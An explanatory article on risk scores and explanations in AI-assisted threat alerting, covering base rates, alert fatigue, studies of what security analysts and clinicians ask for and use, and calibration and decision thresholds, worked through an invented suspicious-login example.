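# Explanations and risk scores for AI threat alerts: testing them against what operators need

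## Alerts, risk scores and the people who act on them

Banks, hospitals and companies use automated systems to find suspicious cases in streams of data too large for people to read, such as card payments, patient records, files and network traffic. When a system rates a case as suspicious enough to show to someone, it raises an alert. An operator, such as a fraud reviewer, clinician or security analyst, receives the alert and decides what to do about it. The alert usually comes with a risk score, a number that either ranks the case against others or states the probability of harm. Many systems now also add an explanation, in a chart or in sentences.

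Many of the best-documented cases come from computer security. A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's networks and works through its security alerts. Its analysts often work in tiers. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes three: the first does initial triage, the second investigates and escalates, and the third does forensics and hunts for intruders.

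### From a login to a decision

Suppose an employee's account signs in from Lisbon at 03:10, an hour after it signed in from Toronto. The login service records the network address, device and time, and a detector compares them with the account's history. Microsoft's "atypical travel" detector looks for two sign-ins from distant places where at least one may be unusual for the user. Microsoft defines sign-in risk as the probability that the request does not come from the account's owner. It says its software scores the sign-in and sorts the score into one of four levels, from no detected risk to high.

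The login may then pass into a second company's software. Elastic's rule *Entra ID High Risk Sign-in* turns high-risk Microsoft sign-ins into alerts with a risk score of 73. Every alert from the rule has this same score, so it does not mean there is a 73% chance that a thief has the account. Elastic's description adds that Microsoft gives no specific details of how it calculates risk, so the analyst who opens the alert cannot recompute Microsoft's risk level.

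A threshold determines whether the analyst sees the alert. The simplest threshold passes on every sign-in rated "high". Many SOCs combine alerts first, as Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) describe step by step in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*. Software gathers the alerts from all detectors and scores each one by rules that experts wrote. It may raise the score if the machine is more important than most. It flags activity for manual review only when the combined risk for one user or machine is high enough. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outbound traffic may each deserve no attention, but on one machine within a day they could mean an infection and data theft. Uetz and colleagues argue that fixed thresholds usually send analysts too many alerts or too few. They would rather rank all the alerts and let analysts work down the list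 until their time runs out.

Suppose the Lisbon login scores high enough for an analyst to review. She can close the alert, phone the employee, end the session and force a new password, or pass the case to a more senior colleague. If she locks out an employee who really is in Lisbon, the company loses a morning's work, but if she closes the alert on a stolen account, the thief keeps access to it.

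### Why most alarms are false

A true alarm is an alert about a real threat, and a false alarm is an alert about something harmless. The base rate is the share of real threats among all cases, before anyone looks at an alert or a score. In an invented example, a company's systems record 100,000 events a day, of which 100 belong to attacks, so the base rate is 0.1%. The detector catches 80 of the attacks and wrongly flags 920 harmless events.

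| | Attacks | Harmless events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |
| No alert | 20 | 98,980 | 99,000 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

This detector looks decent on paper because it finds 80% of attacks and has a false-alarm rate, the share of harmless events that it flags, of 0.92% (920 out of 99,900). But operators see only its 1,000 alerts, not the 98,980 harmless events it correctly ignored, and only 80 of those alerts are real. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that turn out to be real threats, is therefore 8%.

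The cause is the size of the two groups. There are 999 harmless events for every attack, so a tiny fraction of the large group outnumbers a large fraction of the tiny one. Bayes' theorem gives the general form. With base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*:

positive predictive value = *b·d* / (*b·d* + (1 − *b*)·*f*)

With inputs of 0.001, 0.8 and 0.0092, the formula gives the 8%. It also shows where an engineer should spend effort. A detector that caught all 100 attacks, with the same false alarms, would raise the figure only to 9.8%. To make half the alerts real without catching more attacks, the engineer would have to cut the false alarms from 920 to 80, a rate of 0.08%. If attacks became ten times rarer and the detector did not change, fewer than 1% of alerts would be real. Positive predictive value depends on where a detector is used as well as on the detector itself,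 so a figure from a vendor's test network is a poor guide to the value on the buyer's network.

Axelsson made this argument for computer security in 2000, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small site with two intrusions among 100,000 events a day. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. The same arithmetic applies to medical tests. In Axelsson's example, a disease affects one person in 10,000, and a patient who tests positive on a 99% accurate test has about a 1% chance of being ill.

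Practitioners use "false positive rate" loosely, which can mislead by a factor of a hundred. In the example, 0.92% of harmless events cause an alert, while 92% of alerts are false. In one of the success stories that Uetz and colleagues collected, SOCs reported cutting their false positive rate from 78% to 48%, which only makes sense as the share of alerts that are false.

An alert dismissed as false can still be a correct detection. If the employee did fly to Lisbon, or if a company network routes her traffic through Portugal, the detector matched the pattern it was built for, but the login was harmless. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic found in *99% False Positives* that practitioners attributed most of their supposed false positives to such "benign triggers". The best count comes from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, in which Yang, Chen and colleagues studied network alerts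 at a supercomputing centre in Illinois. Of 14.4 million alerts between December 2020 and July 2022, they traced 49% to benign triggers and 27% to failed attacks, and could not explain 24%. Successful attacks accounted for 1,114 alerts, about 0.01%.

So the centre's positive predictive value is 0.01% or at least 27%, depending on whether a failed attack counts as a real threat. Even the figure of 1,114 makes the detector look better than it is, because one incident can produce many alerts. One hijacked database server set off 1,100 in under four hours. Of 11 successful attacks that overlapped with the full four years of alert data, 4 did not show up in the network alerts. These figures describe one unusually open research network and one type of alert, so the percentages will not apply to a bank, but a bank will still need to define what counts as a real threat. In the invented example, an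 attack is anything the operator ought to act on, and benign triggers count as false alarms.

### What arrives with the alert

An analyst with 1,000 alerts and 80 attacks among them wants help telling them apart. Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure*, give the flood of false positives as a reason why analysts demand clear reasoning from a model. For the Lisbon login, she might get any of the following:

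- a score, such as 73 or "high";
- a feature chart, with bars crediting parts of the score to the country, the hour and the device;
- a written rationale, a sentence or two on why the login looks suspicious;
- raw evidence, such as the sign-in records themselves or the employee's travel booking;
- a recommended action, such as "reset the password".

The chart is an example of feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input feature a share of the credit for a score. It describes the model's computation, so it can be right that the country raised the score whether or not a thief has the account. The travel booking is evidence about whether the employee is in Lisbon, with or without the model. An analyst can understand exactly how the model produced the score and still not know whether the employee or a thief is using the account.

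Written rationales mix claims about the case with claims about the model. For example, "flagged because the login came from a new country on an unregistered device" states two facts about the login, which the analyst can look up. It also claims that these facts led the model to flag the login, which she cannot look up. Both facts may be true even if they are not why the model flagged it.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what produced the model's output. If the score was high mainly because of the hour, but the chart shows the country as the main reason, the chart is unfaithful, even if the account turns out to be stolen. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. A foreign country is a plausible reason for suspicion, so an analyst would probably accept the wrong chart without checking it.

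*Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) includes a small illustration of what eight attribution methods pick out in a one-line record of a failed login. "Invalid user", the name "admin" and the network address recur across the methods. Any analyst would have underlined the same items, so the output is plausible and easily mistaken for evidence that a given detector relied on them.

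### Alert fatigue

Operators who face long runs of false alarms start to miss real ones, a problem known as alert fatigue. Ndichu and colleagues define it by three quantities, any of which may exceed what a site can tolerate: the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, the share of harmless alerts that analysts label malicious, and the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. They say analysts cope by suppressing whole classes of alert, skimming by severity, or relying too heavily on the tool's severity score, which then replaces the investigation it was meant to guide.

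Recent figures mainly cover the first quantity, and most come from vendors. One widely repeated claim, cited by Rastogi and colleagues among others, is that SOCs receive 3,832 alerts a day and ignore 62% of them. The count comes from a survey by Vectra AI, which makes detection software. In its next survey, the count fell to 2,992 a day, with 63% unaddressed, according to Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise*. That survey covered 1,450 security staff and managers (Vectra AI, 2026). A Ponemon Institute study commissioned by the vendor Crogl put the average at 4,330 alerts a day, of which a team of seven investigates 37%, according to TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026). *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), a survey of 250 people for the vendor Prophet Security, found a median of only about 100 alerts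 a day and a mean near 1,000, with an average of 28% left uninvestigated.

Readers cannot trace some figures to a source. SANS's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) states that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated and cites SANS's 2025 survey, but Crowley (2025), in *SANS SOC Survey 2025*, reports no such number.

The surveys cannot all be measuring the same thing. If seven people investigate 37% of 4,330 daily alerts, each handles about 229, or one every two minutes of an eight-hour shift. Kohgadai's respondents said a thorough investigation takes 75 minutes on average, so "investigated" must include a brief look in one survey but mean a thorough examination in the other. The meaning of "alert" varies too. Yang and colleagues counted between 24,000 and 134,000 a day in the logs of a centre with nine security staff, before any automatic blocking. The surveys therefore support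 little beyond the claim that many teams leave a large share of alerts unread.

Unread alerts matter because some of them are real attacks. If operators in the invented example opened 370 of their 1,000 alerts at random, they would reach about 30 of the 80 attacks the detector had caught. A useful ranking would put more of the 80 near the top than a random order would.

Reading every alert would not solve the problem either, because people seem to judge alerts less accurately when real threats are rare. Axelsson suspected that staff who saw mostly false alarms would learn to ignore all alarms, but his evidence came from power stations and paper mills. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes a later laboratory study of a security task, in which people practised on alarms that were real either 52% or 12% of the time. Everyone then judged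 a set in which 32% were real. Those who had practised on the set with fewer real threats caught fewer real threats and mistook more false alarms for real ones.

### Agents that investigate

To deal with the backlog, vendors offer language-model agents that do the first investigation. An agent receives the alert, queries other systems for related records, and writes a verdict with reasons. For the Lisbon login, it might pull a month of sign-ins, check whether the device belongs to the company, look up the network address in a list of known attackers, and draft a report that recommends a password reset.

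AI use has spread faster than procedures for it. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) found that 79% of 444 respondents use AI or machine-learning tools, a category much wider than agents, while 36% have made them part of a defined workflow. Crowley warns of "confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge". In Kohgadai's survey, 40% run AI in their SOC, and 72% of those say it has cut investigation time by at least a quarter. None of these AI users lets it act entirely unsupervised, though 30% let it carry out low-risk actions and another 13% also allow medium-risk ones. Among the same group, 57% have a human review every verdict before closure, and 19% rely on the vendor's accuracy figures.

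Agents can work faster than human analysts. Raff and colleagues describe a Cisco study in which several agents took 46 minutes to analyze one fairly simple piece of malware, where a detailed analysis by an experienced person takes hours to weeks. With agents this fast, the reviewer no longer reads the logs herself but a report by the system that chose which logs to fetch. If the agent never looked for the travel booking, even a well-written report may not reveal the gap.

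### Four properties to test

A score, chart or report can go wrong in several ways, and a test for one will not catch the others. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Among logins scored at 8%, about 8 in 100 should prove to be attacks. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what moved the model's score, so testing it requires finding out what actually did. Verifiability is how easily an operator can confirm an explanation without redoing the work. A report that links to the sign-in record is easier to verify than one that only mentions "unusual activity". Decision value is the improvement in expected outcomes that a score or explanation makes possible or actually brings about. Even the most faithful chart has no decision value for an analyst who would have phoned the employee anyway and learned the same thing from the call.

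## What operators need from an alert

An operator's "need" can mean what she asks for, what she uses, or what improves her decisions. Surveys and interviews record requests, and software logs record use. To show an improvement, researchers have to compare decisions made with and without the feature. The analyst with the Lisbon login might tell an interviewer that she wants a chart of the model's reasons, never open the chart at work, and decide better if the alert showed the employee's phone number.

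### What analysts ask for

Rastogi and colleagues collected 248 survey responses from SOC staff and then interviewed 24 analysts, of whom nine do first triage, eleven respond to incidents and four hunt for threats. The survey included mock dashboards with feature attributions, confidence scores and attack timelines.

The interviewees mostly wanted to know what had happened and what to do about it. During triage they looked for concrete signs of an attack, such as a known malicious domain, and for next steps. For context, they wanted to know whether the user had opened the resource at that hour before, whether the domain had appeared in an earlier phishing campaign, and how one alert connected to others. They rarely mentioned using feature charts or uncertainty figures in live work.

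The paper reports that analysts would accept outputs from a less accurate system if they came with explanations that seemed relevant and backed by evidence. It gives no survey figures for this. The clearest support is a remark by one analyst, who said that extra information that was only "60%" accurate would still save time about 60% of the time, and that analysts would learn from experience when it would help.

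Designers can use this finding to see what analysts want, but it also implies a risk, because a wrong output can come with an explanation that seems relevant. A vendor with a weak detector could improve only the explanations, and analysts would accept more of its output, including the errors. Accepting wrong output in this way is called over-reliance. Experience would not reliably correct it, because SOC analysts get patchy feedback. If an analyst closes the alert on a stolen account, the case looks like every other case she has closed until somebody discovers the theft.

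Rastogi and colleagues also propose a "trust–explainability curve", on which trust rises as explanations become more detailed and then falls when the detail overwhelms the reader. The researchers, not the analysts, assigned the trust scores behind the curve, after reading the interview statements. In the 20 published scores, average trust rises from 4.8 out of 10 for low detail to 6.5 for medium and 8.3 for high, with no fall, though the unpublished scores may show one.

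Other analysts have asked for more information about the model. *Towards XAI in the SOC* (Eriksson and Grov, 2022) reports a study in which ten staff at one SOC saw two alerts about network scanning. One came from a hand-written rule that fires when a machine sends more than 50 connection requests in a second. The other came from a neural network, and the researchers showed this alert first without an explanation and then with the three most important features according to SHAP and LIME, two common attribution methods. One participant defined a good alert as one where "you can act on it". The group didn't think either alert would be faster to analyse than the other, though one person expected the features to speed up the work by pointing to values they would never have thought of checking. Many wanted to know more about the model than SHAP and LIME told them, which surprised the researchers,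 who had planned to hide such details.

This seems to conflict with what Rastogi and colleagues heard. The setting may explain part of the difference, since people discussing two sample alerts in an interview have time to be curious about a model, while an analyst with a full queue doesn't have that time. Eriksson and Grov did not time their participants, whose views on speed are therefore guesses.

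People can also ask for explanations that they cannot interpret. Suh, Li and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory (*More Questions than Answers?*, 2024) added SHAP and LIME to a tool that labels source code files by whether they contain machine learning. Users welcomed any kind of explanation but struggled to interpret the highlighted words, especially when SHAP marked a word as strong support for the label and LIME marked it as evidence against the label. Analysts also tended to expect the explanations to retrain the model and correct its mistakes. These are early impressions from demonstrations, without a formal evaluation.

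### What clinicians ask for

Two Dutch papers draw on the same 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts. The original analysis, *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026), reports that clinicians wanted to know which patients a model was trained on, so they could judge whether it suited the patient in front of them. They also wanted clear limits on use, a short summary with details on demand, and performance figures relevant to treatment decisions. Developers usually quote the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well a model ranks cases overall. One clinician pointed out that a model with an AUC of 0.88 can still be poor if its balance between missed cases and false alarms is wrong for the clinical question.

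The reanalysis, *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026), compares the priorities of clinicians and AI experts. Clinicians wanted to know what to do with an output and how much weight to give it against their own judgement. The AI experts put more emphasis on technical characteristics and performance metrics. Clinicians also described learning a system by changing its inputs. One clinician would enter an age of 70 for an unusually fit 80-year-old, to see how a more vigorous patient might respond to treatment. The result is a prediction for a 70-year-old whose other details are the same, which may or may not suit the actual patient. A designer who only asked clinicians what information they wanted might never learn that they use the software this way.

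The interviews have limits. Of 26 clinicians invited, 18 declined, and those who took part were probably keener on AI than their colleagues. Mingels and colleagues suspect that many of the clinicians knew too little about AI to describe their needs fully. Their requests also depended on what the interviewer showed them. For example, their concern about the mix of patients in the training data became more concrete once they saw a sample form with a section on that topic.

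Intensive-care staff in Australia cared more about the alert than about the reasons for it. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses about a tool that predicts patient deterioration up to eight hours ahead. For each example patient, they showed two lists of three reasons for the same alert, each produced by a different attribution method. In one case, only one list contained the vital sign that had triggered the alert. The disagreement did not much trouble the participants, who would use the alert as a prompt to review the patient. Six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and six wanted the tool to show how certain its predictions were or where it might be biased.

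Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new and less as clinicians gain experience with it. This is largely a forecast, because none of the 14 participants reported having used AI-driven decision support. The researchers also chose only cases with correct predictions. Conflicting reasons are easy to tolerate when the alert is right, but clinicians on a real ward do not know in advance whether it is. They can at least examine the patient, whereas the users at MIT Lincoln Laboratory had to judge a label on a file of code, which may be why the same kind of disagreement confused them.

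### What analysts use

In *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues (2022) at Sandia National Laboratories in the US tested explanations in a working SOC, where a team of 11 analysts took turns handling incidents. The team already had a classifier that labelled PDFs and macros as malicious, benign or uncertain. For each file, the new tool listed the ten features that most influenced the label, with red bars pointing towards malicious and green bars towards benign. TreeSHAP, a feature-attribution method, computed the bars. To avoid interrupting the analysts, the researchers used software to record clicks and cursor movements for 36 days before the tool was introduced and 43 days after.

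The classifier raised 2,834 alerts over the two periods. Analysts promoted 17 of them to "events", which get a deeper investigation. They opened the existing explanation for 2 of 9 events before the change and the new one for 2 of 8 afterwards. The researchers had expected analysts to look for explanations more often because the tool was new. They invited all 11 analysts to fill in a questionnaire on trust and satisfaction and received one response.

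Part of the reason was that analysts made their decisions in an incident-tracking system, which showed the classifier's label but not the explanation. To see the bars, they had to switch to a second program and expand a menu. The researchers ran a one-day training, but not everyone could attend, and some analysts said they didn't use the tool because they had missed the training.

Nyre-Yu and colleagues think there was a deeper reason. The classifier was one of several detectors that often gave conflicting results, and an analyst who wants to know whether a PDF is malicious can look at the PDF. Working out why one detector labelled the file as it did takes time and may still leave the analyst unsure. They call it "a false premise" that understanding the model's rationale would help with triage.

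The data cannot support a conclusion that strong. Operators opened an explanation in 2 of 9 events and later in 2 of 8, which is too few to tell whether use changed. Among events with an opened explanation, the average time to close rose from 85 to 724 minutes, but each average covers only two events, and one of the later ones stayed open for about a day. People may not use a tool they have to go and find, even if it would help them.

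The published counts also leave out the 2,817 alerts that analysts did not promote, which would include any attack they wrongly dismissed. According to the paper's abstract, the tool did not improve the accuracy of decisions, but the figures measure agreement with the classifier rather than accuracy. Analysts agreed with the classifier's label in 15 of the 17 events and disagreed in one. In the remaining event, the label was "uncertain". The classifier had labelled 11 of the 17 files benign, so something other than its label presumably led analysts to investigate those 11.

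The deployment does show that people may leave an explanation unopened even after training. Analysts' queries to a general-purpose chatbot hint at what they look for when they can ask anything. Ndichu and colleagues describe a study in which 45 analysts at one organisation sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months, about seven per analyst per month. The largest group, 31%, involved understanding, analysing or writing commands, and another 22% involved writing and editing text. An analyst who finds an unfamiliar command in a log needs to know what it does, and a chart of the detector's reasons would not tell her. Some analysts became steady users, but 41% of the interactions were one-off conversations. The counts do not show whether GPT-4's answers were right or led to better investigations. Unlike a log of clicks, watching analysts at work, as in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), can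 reveal why people use or ignore a tool.

### The same explanation in other jobs

The Sandia tool did interest the people who maintain the classifier, three of whom Nyre-Yu and colleagues interviewed. An incident responder has to decide whether one file is dangerous, and can often do so without thinking about the model's behaviour. A maintainer has to examine that behaviour to find out whether the model gets similar files wrong and whether adding this one to the training data would help.

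All three maintainers wanted a confidence figure, which the tool lacked. It showed only ten of the model's hundreds of features, so a reader could not add up the bars to see whether the model had chosen "malicious" narrowly or by a wide margin. Maintainers look for errors and borderline cases, and a confidence figure would help them find both. They also expect confidence to rise as the model improves. They thought low confidence should prompt analysts to look more closely.

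They also asked for the total weight of evidence on each side, definitions for feature names such as "pdf text keyword view", and the part of the file that triggered each feature. A responder could use the triggering part too, because it is evidence about the file.

The interviews also showed that the main maintainer trusted the analysts' decisions more than the model's, while the analysts tended to agree with the model. If maintainers use the analysts' decisions to correct the model, they will miss any mistake that the analysts and the model both make.

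Needs also differ within a SOC. In interviews by Rastogi and colleagues, triage analysts wanted a short summary and an action to take. Incident responders preferred an account that linked alerts across several systems, and threat hunters wanted the model's internals and its uncertainty. Only four threat hunters took part, so their preferences are a weak basis for designing a product.

Some requests for explanations may have little to do with reaching the right verdict. Singh and Mulgund (2025) interviewed twelve security professionals for *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification with AI Under Infobesity*. They found that explanations create work, because someone has to read and check them, and that the prospect of having to defend a decision affects when people overrule the system. An analyst may want a written reason in the case file even when it would not change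 what she does.

Auditors and the people affected by a decision need different information from the analyst. An auditor may have to reconstruct the Lisbon case months later. The senior staff in Rastogi and colleagues' interviews wanted explanations to be traceable and reproducible, and the researchers recommend recording when each one was produced and by which model, along with the settings and training data used. The analyst has little use for that record at 03:10. The employee who loses access to her account needs to know what happened, which facts the decision relied on and how to get a mistake corrected. She can also supply the missing fact that she is in Lisbon. But a full list of the signals that triggered the lockout would help a thief avoid them next time, so the company has a reason to tell her less than it tells the auditor.

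### What improves decisions

To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers have to give the same cases to similar operators, some with the explanation and some without, and check their decisions against the correct answers. Some have done this with fraud analysts. How often analysts open an explanation doesn't show whether it helps, because one they open once in 500 alerts could still stop them from dismissing a serious attack, and one they open every time could make their decisions worse.

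In a small comparison by Rastogi and colleagues, analysts triaged ten alerts with either basic explanations or explanations adapted to their role. The adapted version cut the average time per alert from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes. With it, analysts' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time, against 64% with the basic version. They do not report how many people took part or how many verdicts were correct, so analysts may have made more mistakes when they worked faster. Matching trust to the model's confidence is also only wise if that confidence is justified.

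Adding explanations to an AI's recommendation could do more harm than good in some situations, according to a *Nature Medicine* study described by DHInsights (2026). The study asked primary care physicians and laypeople to diagnose skin lesions from images with help from AI. The reason may be that the mere presence of an explanation is persuasive. If so, giving people the explanations they ask for could lead them to worse decisions.

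### Five questions to test

Requests from analysts and clinicians are still a useful source of questions, provided that a test could show each answer to be wrong. Most of these requests fit under five questions. The answers below are invented.

| Operator's question | Possible answer for the Lisbon login | How to test such answers |
|---|---|---|
| Is it real? | Probably not the employee: her calendar puts her in Toronto | Establish the truth for a sample of alerts, including dismissed ones, and count the correct verdicts |
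| How sure is the system? | About 80 in 100 logins like this are attacks | Group alerts by stated probability and count how many in each group were real |
| What shows it? | Links to the sign-in record and the calendar | Ask operators to confirm each claim, time them, and count the claims they cannot confirm |
| What happens if I wait? | Whoever is logged in can keep reading payroll files | Compare the predicted harm and its timing with past incidents or staged attacks |
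| What should I do next? | Phone the employee; end the session if she does not answer | Compare outcomes with and without the advice, counting needless lockouts as well as missed thefts |

Analysts have limited time to spend on the answers. Suh and colleagues say that designers should ask, among other questions, how long a user has to interpret an explanation. A test that gives operators unlimited time will not show whether they could use the answers during a shift.

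The effect of waiting is probably the hardest to test, because operators act on the alerts they believe. If a nurse responds to a deterioration alert and the patient recovers, the prediction looks like a false alarm, even if the patient would have deteriorated without her help. In a SOC, testers can stage an attack and let it run in a copy of the network. They can also trace what happened after alerts that nobody opened in time.

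## What a risk score has to mean

A note that "about 80 in 100 logins like this are attacks" gives the analyst a probability, which a tester can check by counting how many such logins were attacks. Many of the numbers and labels she sees are not probabilities. Some scores only rank alerts, so an alert at 73 comes before one at 47, but neither number means anything alone. A severity label such as "high" often combines the chance of an attack with the harm it would do.

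The mixing happens in stages. Whoever writes a detection rule usually chooses its severity level. Sigma, a common rule format, has five levels, from "informational" to "critical". Software may then adjust the score for the importance of the machine. Uetz and colleagues left this step out of their tests because they consider it largely subjective. Ndichu and colleagues report that scores combining several signals are common in working SOCs.

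Suppose one alert has a 20% chance of being an attack that would do 10 units of harm, and another has a 2% chance of being an attack that would do 100. The expected harm is 2 units in both cases, so giving them the same priority is reasonable. But an analyst who sees only "high" on both cannot tell which attack is more likely and which would do more harm. She also cannot sensibly update the label after calling the employee in Lisbon, because the call changes the probability that a thief has the account but not the harm a thief could do.

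### Discrimination, calibration and the Brier score

Discrimination is how well a score separates real threats from harmless cases. The AUC, the ranking measure that developers usually quote, is the chance that a randomly chosen real threat has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case, with ties counting half. If *s*₁ is the threat's score and *s*₀ the harmless case's score:

AUC = P(*s*₁ > *s*₀) + ½ · P(*s*₁ = *s*₀)

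Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Only the order matters, so doubling every score changes nothing.

Good ranking helps a busy team a lot. Uetz and colleagues ranked eight sets of alerts by severity and got an average AUC of 0.72. A weighted combination of five simple signals, such as how many different rules had fired on the same machine within an hour, reached 0.92. In one set, with 51 real alerts among 1,819, an analyst who read the top tenth of the combined ranking would find 50 of them. The top tenth by severity would contain about 8, only slightly more than the 5 expected in a random tenth. Only one of the eight sets came from a real company network, though the results there were among the best.

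Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, is a separate property. If *y* is 1 for a real threat and 0 for a harmless case, a score is calibrated when, for every value *p* that it takes:

P(*y* = 1 | score = *p*) = *p*

To test this, testers sort alerts into groups with similar scores and compare the average score in each group with the share that proved real. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of alerts in each group. With *n* alerts in total and *n*ₖ in group *k*:

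calibration error = Σ (*n*ₖ/*n*) · |average score in *k* − share real in *k*|

A score can pass this test and still be useless. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that always states its own average accuracy as its confidence. Its calibration error is zero, but its right and wrong answers get the same number. A detector that scored every alert at 8% in a queue where 8% of alerts are real would have the same problem.

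The Brier score is sensitive to both properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened:

Brier score = (1/*n*) · Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better, and a score of zero means that every real threat got 100% and every harmless case got 0%. A forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes rather than exaggerating.

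### When to investigate

Suppose that investigating an alert costs 1, perhaps an hour of an analyst's time, and missing an attack costs 10. If the alert has probability *p* of being real, closing it has an expected cost of 10*p*, while investigating costs 1 whether or not the alert is real. Investigating has the lower expected cost when *p* is above 0.1, which is the action threshold. In general, if *C* is the cost of acting and *L* is the loss from failing to act, the rule is to act when *p* > *C*/*L*. Weather services use the same rule to decide when to take protective action before a storm, and CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research partnership, sets out the costs in a two-by-two table.

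Some security and medical papers use a slightly different formula. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, also weight an investigation at 1 and a missed attack at 10, but get a threshold of 0.0909 (1/11) because they count the effort of investigating harmless alerts but not real attacks. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* applies this version to medical tests. A man who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer, but not below, implicitly treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because the odds at 20% are one to four. The two formulas nearly agree when a miss is far worse than an investigation. If a miss were only twice as bad, the first formula would give a threshold of 50% and the second 33%.

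Chowdhury and Tanvir report that their threshold greatly reduces losses, but no analysts took part in the study. They simulated an analyst misled by the display as someone who escalates only alerts scored above 70%, which makes large losses from missed threats almost certain. Their safety rule for uncertain alerts has no effect, because it covers alerts between 45% and 55%, all of which the 9% threshold already escalates.

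Suppose the detector sorts the invented queue of 1,000 alerts, 80 of them real, into two bands. The high band has 200 alerts, of which 64 are real (32%). The low band has 800, of which 16 are real (2%). Assume that investigating a real alert always finds the attack. Investigating everything costs 1,000. Investigating nothing costs 800, for 80 missed attacks. Investigating only the high band costs 360, which is 200 for the investigations plus 160 for the 16 attacks missed in the low band. With perfect knowledge, the cost would be 80, for investigating only the real attacks.

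Suppose the vendor relabels the bands 90% and 30%. The ranking is the same, but both labels are above the 10% threshold, so an analyst who follows it investigates all 1,000 alerts, which is worse than investigating none. The table compares the original labels and the vendor's new ones with three other possibilities.

| Labels on the alerts | AUC | Calibration error | Brier score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
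| 32% high band, 2% low band | 0.83 | 0 | 0.059 | 360 |
| 32% high band, 11% low band | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.066 | 1,000 |
| 8% on every alert | 0.50 | 0 | 0.074 | 800 |
| 0% on every alert | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.080 | 800 |
| 90% high band, 30% low band | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.189 | 1,000 |

The labels in the second row have the second-best Brier score but tie for the highest cost. Moving the low band from 2% to 11% is a small error, but it puts 800 alerts above the threshold. A vendor who exaggerated only the high band, from 32% to 90%, would not harm this decision, because the analyst should investigate those alerts anyway. A general measure of calibration is therefore a poor substitute for checking the labels near the threshold operators use.

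Relabelling is easy to undo if someone has recorded which alerts were real. If 32% of the "90%" alerts and 2% of the "30%" alerts were real, an engineer can change the labels to 32% and 2%. This is called recalibration. It cannot help the detector that gives every alert 8%, because identical scores don't distinguish real alerts from false ones.

Probabilities also matter less when the team is limited by time. If it can investigate only 100 alerts, it should take the 100 highest-ranked, whatever their labels, and it will find about 32 attacks. Calibrated labels would still let the manager see that the other 100 high-band alerts were worth investigating, which is a reason to hire more people.

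### How calibration fails

A score calibrated last year can be wrong today because the base rate has changed. Suppose attacks become ten times rarer, so that 920 false alerts now arrive with 8 real ones. In the high band, about 6 of 142 alerts are real, or 4.5%, but the band is still labelled 32%. An analyst who trusts the label incurs a loss of 142 from investigating that band and 16 from missing attacks in the low band, about 158 in total. Closing every alert would bring a loss of 80. The AUC is still 0.83, so a team that monitors only the ranking would not notice the change.

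An engineer who knows the new base rate can correct the labels. The odds of an attack in each band fall by the same factor as the odds in the whole queue, which here drop tenfold, from 64:136 to 6.4:136. This correction works only if attacks and harmless events still look as they did before. That is a risky assumption in security because attackers change their methods.

Calibration is hard to check when threats are rare. Suppose testers investigate 300 alerts labeled as having a 0.1% chance of being an attack, and find no attacks. The true rate could still be close to 1%, because at that rate about one in twenty samples of 300 alerts would contain no attacks. The Brier score is little help, because a detector that assigns 0% to everything gets an almost perfect score when nearly everything is harmless.

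Uetz and colleagues noticed this problem and gave real and false alerts equal weight in their version of the Brier score. In the two-band example, however, the labels that score best under this weighting are 84% and 19%, which would be correct only if half the alerts in the queue were real. Both are above the 10% threshold, so an analyst who used them would investigate every alert. Uetz and colleagues also describe a score as perfectly calibrated if it gives 1 to every real alert and 0 to every false one. This describes perfect prediction, a much higher standard that the correct labels of 32% and 2% would fail.

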